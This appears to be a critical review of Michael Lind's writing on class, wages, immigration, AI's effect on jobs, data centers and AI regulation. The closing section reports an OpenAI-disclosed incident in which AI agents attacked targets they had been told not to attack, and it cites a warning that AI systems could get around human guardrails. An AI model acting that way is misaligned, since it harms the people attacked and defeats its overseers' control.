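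Lind's evidence is mostly what populist leaders did in office. Trump had a union leader speak at the Republican convention and served fries at a McDonald's during the campaign. After he won, he seated technology billionaires near the front at his inauguration and put Musk in charge of cutting the federal government, which Lind says blue-collar voters had not asked for. Boris Johnson campaigned for Brexit, and immigration to Britain then rose.

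This is good evidence about the leaders but reveals little about their voters. Lind points out that capitalists are far too few to win an election, so millions of workers must have had reasons of their own, and he still calls their discontent "quite real". The revision therefore does not undermine the book's account of lost power, but it does change what to expect from populism, since people who dislike unions are unlikely to rebuild them.

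It also makes his remedy harder to achieve. Lind, following Burnham, holds that workers can win concessions but need dissident members of the elite to lead a revolution. Russell complained in 1997 that Lind relied on the powerful to lead his revolution. Lind still held this view in 2026, when the elite dissidents who had emerged were Trump and Musk.

### Hell to Pay

*Hell to Pay* (2023) deals with the economic part of the problem. Lind states its thesis in *Why bad jobs are the root of America's problems*, arguing that low-wage jobs have "worsened if not caused" falling fertility, loneliness, conflicts over identity and political polarization, and that these jobs have spread because workers lost power.

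The book begins with what Lind calls "the big lie", the idea that people earn what their skills are worth. In the standard theory, competition pushes a wage toward the worker's marginal revenue product, the extra revenue the employer gets by having that worker. According to a hostile review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Lind objects that nobody can calculate this for one person in a multinational corporation. He concludes that pay depends on bargaining power.

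A worker can bargain by threatening to strike with others or to leave for another job, and either threat is weaker if the employer can easily find a replacement. Most of the practices Lind describes work on one of these points:

- Employers hire specialized law firms and consultants to keep unions out. The Dispatch adds right-to-work laws, which let workers in unionized workplaces avoid paying for the union.
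- Non-compete clauses stop people from taking a job with a rival. Some technology and fast-food companies also agreed not to hire one another's workers.
- Companies move work abroad or hire immigrants at home, which Lind calls "global labor arbitrage".

Lind also blames what he calls the anti-worker welfare state. Employees of Walmart and McDonald's receive more than $1 billion a year in benefits such as food stamps and Medicaid, which he regards as a public subsidy for low pay. The subsidy is small per worker, since $1 billion divided among Walmart's roughly 1.6 million American workers alone is about $600 each.

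Lind describes college as an arms race in which people need ever more credentials for the same jobs. He traces part of this to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. It restricted hiring tests with discriminatory effects unless they were related to the job, but employers could ask for a degree instead.

This book is compatible with *Big Is Beautiful*, which praised large companies for their wages, because a large company can pay more than a small one and still pay less than it would if it had to deal with a union. But someone who read only the earlier book would not learn how hard big employers have worked to avoid dealing with unions.

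#### Have wages really stagnated?

Quillette's *The Real Cost of Cheap Labour* (2023), a sympathetic review, says that real wages have been stagnant for five decades. Lind's own figures are slightly better. Over about forty years, earnings rose by 63.2 percent for workers at the 95th percentile, 15.1 percent for those in the middle and 3.3 percent for those at the 10th percentile. He also cites an index from American Compass, a nationalist think tank, which estimates how long a typical worker must work to provide a year of middle-class life for a family of four. For men, this rose from 30 weeks in 1985 to 53 weeks, more than a full year, in 2018.

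The Cato Institute's reviewer objects that earnings depend on hours as well as hourly pay, and cites a critique by Scott Winship and Jeremy Horpedahl, who found that earnings rose substantially once they corrected the index. The reviewer also notes that the share of families with incomes above $100,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between 1967 and 2023. But many more married women had jobs by 2023, so family income could rise a good deal without much change in hourly wages. Neither side's figures settle the question, and even if Lind is right that pay at the bottom barely grew, he still has to show that employers held it down.

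Here the reviewer's main argument is that a worker who produces much more than he earns can get a raise by moving to another employer. This is a good argument where workers are free to move, but non-competes and no-poach agreements exist to stop them. The reviewer makes a stronger point when he says that Lind never shows how much these practices lower wages overall. He is also right that skill and bargaining can both explain wages, since skill limits what an employer can afford to pay and bargaining helps decide how close the wage comes to that limit.

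#### Immigration

Lind's evidence on immigration is weak. He relies on a 1988 government study that found several cases in which illegal immigrants had harmed the employment of American workers. The Cato Institute cites more recent research that found no net harm and quotes a National Academy of Sciences review that calls the overall effect on native-born workers' wages "very small". The review says any losses most likely fall on earlier immigrants and on native-born workers who did not finish high school.

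Those workers are a small part of the working class as Lind defines it, so immigration is unlikely to explain why the whole class has fallen behind.

On Thinking Class, Lind said that he once believed in open borders but changed his mind because unions and black Americans had long seen immigration as an employer's tool for weakening unions and lowering pay. He repeated his old charge that professionals favor immigration because it gives them cheap services, and noted that Trump had never required all businesses to check whether their workers were legal residents. These points concern who expected to gain or lose from immigration, but don't establish who did. A better argument would be that immigration does its damage by making unions harder to organize, which studies of wages alone might miss, though he would need evidence for that too.

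#### The remedies

Lind wants every job to pay a living wage. In industries with large employers, unions and companies would negotiate pay for the whole sector, so that no firm could gain by paying less than the others. Wage boards would set pay at small firms. According to the Kirkus review of *Hell to Pay*, he calls collective bargaining the "central issue" and would also restrict offshoring and the hiring of immigrants. He would expand Social Security and Medicare and abolish benefits that go only to the poor. He also wants protective tariffs, though he expressed doubts about them in 2012.

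The Cato reviewer warns that a high wage floor would price some people out of work, and that the government would then have to support them fully instead of partly. The risk depends on how high the floor is, and a single living wage would be much riskier in rural Mississippi than in Seattle. The reviewer also points out that fertility has fallen in most rich countries, in some faster than in the United States. Finland is a difficult case for Lind because it has strong unions and negotiates pay by sector, yet its birth rate is lower than America's.

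Commonweal found the book's analysis compelling and agreed that workers need more bargaining power. That power would be hard to get in practice. Sectoral bargaining needs unions that can represent a whole industry, and hardly any American industry outside government still has them. The state could create wage boards without such unions, but then officials would decide what workers earn, and most officials belong to the managerial elite.

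## Magazine columns and views on AI, 2020 to 2026

Lind was a columnist for *Tablet*, an American Jewish magazine of politics and culture, in the early 2020s. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, still gives him that title. In "The New National American Elite" (*Tablet*, January 2021), he argued that America's separate regional upper classes, which had their own universities and manners, have merged into one national class. He thought fast-changing progressive vocabulary such as "Latinx" marked who belonged, because outsiders could not keep up with it. That may well be one of the effects of such words, but it doesn't show that professionals adopted them to keep anyone out. Lind has also written for *Compact* and *City Journal*.

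Lind now writes mainly for UnHerd, a British online magazine. It published his "Britain's new class war" in February 2020, just after *The New Class War* came out, but he didn't write for it regularly until 2023. He is now a columnist there and published fifteen articles between January and the start of September 2026. Most are about American politics. "Beware tech-bro economics" (December 2025) was his first article there with a title about the technology industry, and three of his 2026 columns deal with AI.

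### Two middle classes

In *The lie of the white-collar job* (February 2026), Lind argues that there are two middle classes and that AI threatens the jobs of mainly the upper one. He describes each class as a "lifestyle package" with three parts.

| | Upper middle class | Lower middle class |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Well paid, requires a degree, preferably at a large and prestigious institution | Decently paid, usually requires a high school diploma or some further training |
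| House | A showpiece and a speculative asset | A place to run a business, make and repair things, or rent out a room |
| Care of children and the old | Paid staff and institutions | Mostly relatives |

The middle class that emerged after the Second World War was a lower middle class. In 1960 only 7.7 percent of Americans had a bachelor's degree, and a family counted as middle class if it had a home, a car and a television. In Lind's account, the American dream came to mean the life of a successful lawyer or doctor during the Reagan and Clinton years. He thinks those professions owed their incomes partly to talent and partly to the American Bar Association and the American Medical Association, which used licensing to limit competition. Politicians nevertheless told everybody that a degree would bring the same life. This message suited universities, which wanted more applicants, and employers,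 who preferred to blame low wages on a lack of skills.

The share of Americans with a degree rose from 16.2 percent in 1980 to 38.7 percent in 2024. Lind compares this with the 19.3 percent of job advertisements that required a degree in 2025. He concludes that half or more of college-educated professionals belong to a "pseudo-upper middle class" that cannot afford the life it was promised.

The figures for degree holders match the Census Bureau's figures for people aged 25 and over. The earlier figures come from the census taken every ten years, and the last apparently comes from the bureau's household survey, which put the 1980 share at 17 percent. The difference between the two sources is too small to affect the argument.

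The figure for job advertisements is much weaker evidence. It resembles a series from the job site Indeed, whose researchers reported in early 2024 that about half of the site's postings mentioned no educational requirement. An employer who hires only graduates doesn't always say so. Postings also measure hiring rather than the number of existing jobs. If 40 of every 100 jobs need a degree and people keep them for eight years on average, but keep the other 60 for three, employers will advertise 5 graduate jobs and 20 others each year. Only 20 percent of the advertisements will ask for a degree, although 40 percent of the jobs need one.

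Lind has better evidence in two figures he credits to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A year after graduation, 52 percent of graduates work in occupations that don't require their degree, and after ten years 45 percent still do. The same numbers appear in *Talent Disrupted*, a 2024 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the Strada Education Foundation. The New York Fed classifies occupations differently and gets about a third for graduates of all ages. Even that lower share supports Lind's claim that universities produced more graduates than the professions could absorb.

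But he then says that college was a bad decision for around half of graduates or more, which does not follow. *Talent Disrupted* also found that graduates in these jobs earned about a quarter more than people with only a high school diploma. Some of them would have earned more anyway, and the rest of the gain has to cover tuition and several years of lost pay. Lind would need to do that calculation, and the answer would probably differ a lot between an expensive private college and a cheap public one.

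### What AI would do to them

Lind thinks the upper middle class grew too large and would have shrunk even without AI, though the automation of "knowledge jobs" may speed up its decline. He expects software to write wills, diagnose patients and grade papers, and to replace loan officers, middle managers and executives who mostly hold meetings and send emails. He thinks nurses, caregivers, police officers and mechanics are safer for now because robots that can do physical work will take longer to arrive.

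He also thinks the lower middle class could gain. Someone who bakes cookies at home can already do the accounts with software and find customers online. A hobbyist with a 3-D printer can make furniture or musical instruments in the garage, and telemedicine may allow an ailing parent to live with the family instead of in an institution. Lind says the obstacles are mostly legal, since local rules often forbid home businesses, "granny flats" and lodgers, and he would repeal many of these rules. He cites his grandmother, a bank teller in East Austin who rented one of her two bedrooms to university students. Her neighbors included a woman who ran a beauty parlor at home and a preacher who paid for his prison ministry by mowing lawns.

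The neighborhood sounds pleasant, but it is an odd ideal for Lind, who co-wrote *Big Is Beautiful*. The book argues that big firms are better than small ones on almost every count. Lind could answer that new tools have made small workshops more productive, and he does say that garages won't replace factories for cars or aircraft. But the 3-D printers in factories are improving too, so he would have to show that the gap between small and large producers is closing.

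Lind's own theory of wages raises another problem. In *Hell to Pay* he argued that pay depends on how easily an employer can replace a worker. If AI puts large numbers of office workers out of a job, many will retrain as nurses or electricians. Employers will then find it easier to replace the people who already do that work, which can lower their pay even if their jobs are safe from robots. The unemployed office workers will also have less money to spend on the cookies and the spare room.

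#### Several incomes instead of a dole

Lind accepts that sufficiently advanced technology might cause widespread unemployment. He objects to the common assumption that people would then need either a well-paid job or a universal dole, and thinks it reflects the outlook of professionals. A lower-middle-class household can combine one or two full-time wages with a side business, rental income, and savings from doing its own repairs. It may also receive Social Security, child allowances and, if necessary, food stamps. Lind argues that in a "robotic jobs apocalypse" the government could gradually raise these payments. He thinks this would be easier than giving everyone a stipend, or a stake in stocks and bonds like Tony Blair's "baby bonds" and the "Trump Accounts".

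This has the practical advantage that the agencies and payment systems already exist. But the existing programs would miss many people who had lost their jobs. Social Security goes mostly to the retired, the disabled and their families. The refundable part of the federal child tax credit, the nearest US equivalent to a child allowance, requires some earnings. Most adults without children can get food stamps for only three months in three years unless they work or train for at least 20 hours a week. In a real jobs crisis, Congress would have to remove these conditions, and the result would resemble the dole that Lind wants to avoid.

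Lind has also changed his position on benefits that go only to the poor. Three years earlier he wanted to abolish them, arguing that they subsidize bad employers, but here he would increase them if necessary.

### Firms like oil wells

Lind was less optimistic in his 2026 interview with Thinking Class, where he said he expected AI to eliminate many jobs for junior lawyers and paralegals because much of their work is looking up earlier cases. He thinks several generations of office workers have seen themselves as elite professionals when they were "basically clerks".

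Lind also argued that the typical large organization of the twentieth century, including law firms and universities, was run like a factory. It had thousands of workers and a hierarchy of supervisors, and the owner had to rely on all of them to carry out his wishes. Lind thinks the typical firm of the future may resemble an oil well, a very expensive piece of equipment with a small crew. This would give the owner more power and partly reverse Burnham's managerial revolution.

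It would also weaken workers. Unions got much of their countervailing power from the threat to stop production, and Lind observed that an oil field never had enormous numbers of workers who could shut it down. The change that shrinks the managerial elite would therefore also make it harder to restore the bargain between classes that Lind has spent years defending.

For everyone else he predicted something like the old Texas oil economy, in which a rich and technically advanced industry hired few people and most people around it lived on other work. Most would be self-employed or work for small firms, and the best employer would often be the government, as the post office once was in farming counties. He expected many of the jobs to be in health care, paid for by the state because patients could not afford it. He thought that medical complexes like the one in Houston, which employ everyone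 from brain surgeons to janitors, could become what car factories were in the 20th century.

The money would have to come from taxes on the owners of capital, or on landlords. Lind drew on the economist David Ricardo, who feared that landlords would raise rents until they took most of industry's profits. But it is unclear who would make the owners pay if they become stronger and workers can no longer strike. Lind's general view is that weak politicians sell themselves to business while powerful ones extort it. His example of extortion was a committee chairman who protects a bank in return for a campaign contribution and a seat on its board for his niece. Extortion of this kind might take some wealth from business, but it would not fund nursing homes.

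He also gave a reason to doubt his forecast about professionals. He said elites can keep their positions long after they stop being useful, as Europe's aristocracies did until the First World War. Lawyers and doctors are well placed to do the same, because if they built cartels through licensing, as he argues in the February column, they can use licensing to stop software from practicing law or medicine without them.

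In the February column Lind writes as if the victims will mostly be vice-presidents and middle managers, but people applying for their first office job may suffer first. His interviewer said that Britain's four big accounting firms had cut graduate openings by about half in two years. By Lind's account, these young people did what politicians and universities told them to do. However, cuts like these only weakly support his theory. He expected white-collar work to shrink with or without AI, so a fall in hiring would seem to confirm his view whatever the cause.

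### Data centers

In *In defense of data centers*, Lind opposed both a one-year ban on building new AI data centers in New York and a bill for a national moratorium, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. As of June 2026, the New York legislature had passed the state ban, but the governor had not yet signed it.

Lind accepts two of the main complaints, that data centers use enormous amounts of water and electricity, and he calls it "reasonable and necessary" to stop them from exhausting local supplies or raising other customers' bills. He also dismisses some Republicans' claim that China is behind the opposition, and thinks people who oppose all AI regulation are as misguided as the technophobes.

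Lind opposes a moratorium on data centers, arguing that almost every complaint about them would apply equally to a new factory, including the factories that Americans hope to bring back from China. He sees the campaign as the latest project of a coalition that has opposed nuclear power, dams and pipelines since the 1970s, each time with a list of reasons designed to appeal to different groups. He also argues that disliking a project's investors is not a reason to oppose it. In his view, the merits of the Keystone oil pipeline did not depend on whether the Koch brothers, who were major Republican donors, would profit from it. In the long run he worries more about residents who just want to protect the view from their homes, because all land is near somebody's home and a country that gave every resident a veto could build nothing.

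Lind compares a ban on data centers with a hypothetical ban on railroads in the Gilded Age. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but it works less well against a one-year pause, which a state might use to write the rules on water and electricity that Lind wants. If Richard White is right that Congress paid for many of the western lines too early, a short delay in building railroads would not always have been foolish.

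#### The Gallup poll

Lind cites a May 2026 Gallup survey in which half of those who opposed data centers in their area mentioned effects on resources, chiefly water and energy. Twenty percent mentioned higher costs and 16 percent pollution. Only 12 percent worried about jobs, and 4 percent said they were scared of AI or thought it would take over. Lind reasonably concludes that most opponents have practical concerns.

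Lind then draws a different conclusion from two other results. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed, by 56 percent to 39, and women more likely than men, by 55 percent to 43. Since most data centers go up in Republican areas, he reasons that a Democratic woman in a big city must be more worried than a Republican man who lives near a likely site. He calls her concern "just virtue-signaling and play-acting".

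Democratic women are probably more opposed than Republican men, since Democrats and women are each more opposed, but separate results for party and sex don't show by how much. His figures also don't show where people live. Many Republicans live nowhere near a planned data center, so the party's average may hide strong opposition among those who live near one. The country's largest cluster of data centers is in Loudoun County, Virginia, a populous suburb that votes Democratic in presidential elections. City residents can also have a direct interest, because they often share a power grid with data centers many miles away.

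Lind's inference about motives is worse. The reasons he quotes came from people who opposed data centers in their own areas. A woman in Chicago who says she doesn't want one nearby is not pretending to worry about farmers. She may have picked up the opinion from her party, as people of both parties often do, but Lind would need to know her reasons to conclude that, and the only reasons he reports from the poll are practical.

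### Superintelligence

Sanders's press release listed four reasons for the moratorium: land and water, electricity costs, lost jobs, and the danger that AI "could soon become smarter than humans and escape human control". Lind remarks that if a "Silicon God" were a real threat, one would expect it to come first on the list.

The order of a list is poor evidence even of what its author believes. Sanders may have begun with what is most certain, or with what voters care about, and on Gallup's figures water and electricity are much better openings than a machine takeover. Speakers also often save the gravest point for last. Even if Sanders did not believe in the danger of a takeover at all, that would not make the danger any smaller.

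The omission weakens the column because Lind himself sets this danger apart, saying that every objection except runaway computers could also be raised against ordinary factories. A moratorium on data centers would be a clumsy response to a water shortage, but it makes more sense for someone who thinks that more computing power will soon produce a machine nobody can control. On Thinking Class, he said only that he was skeptical that humanity would be absorbed into a "silicon god" and that he suffered from "apocalypse fatigue". He has heard predictions of decline all his life, which is a sensible reason to ask for evidence but doesn't show that this prediction is wrong.

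He gave a fuller answer in September in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, which compares three policies: self-regulation by the industry, a comprehensive new law for AI, and existing law with modifications. He prefers the third. He argues that self-regulation has worked mostly in industries that can do the public little harm. He also objects that both alternatives treat AI as a single technology. "There is no 'one' AI", he writes, and he describes it as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security.

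In support, Lind says that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, agree that existing laws are adequate with some changes. Trump did say that the criminal and civil courts could deal with bad conduct. Khan's words support Lind's claim less than he suggests. In the passage he quotes, she says that companies are not exempt from existing law, but also that "new efforts" must accompany enforcement.

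Regulating AI by use makes sense for many purposes. A program that reads X-rays should be regulated like other medical devices, by people who know medicine. But the leading AI companies sell general models that may each draft contracts, write software and look for security flaws. If a model has a dangerous ability, the danger exists before anyone chooses a sector to use it in.

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view from Lind on loss of control. Mark Honigsbaum's *Regulate or die!* (2026) summarizes an open letter that Amodei published the same month. Amodei warned that once each generation of AI systems can build a smarter one, they might quickly get around the guardrails people had set. Honigsbaum connects this warning with an incident disclosed by OpenAI, in which a group of its AI agents carried out cyberattacks on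 targets they had been told not to attack. He also notes that expert estimates of the chance of extinction range from 1 to 50 percent.

Amodei runs a company that would be subject to any new rules, so a skeptic can suspect him of wanting rules that his smaller competitors could not afford. Whatever his motives, the incident at OpenAI shows that a company can lose control of its own agents in a limited way, though it was far from a takeover. Prosecutors could bring charges after an attack like that, as Lind and Khan would want. But the threat of prosecution works by making companies careful, and it would be little use against a system that its makers could no longer stop.
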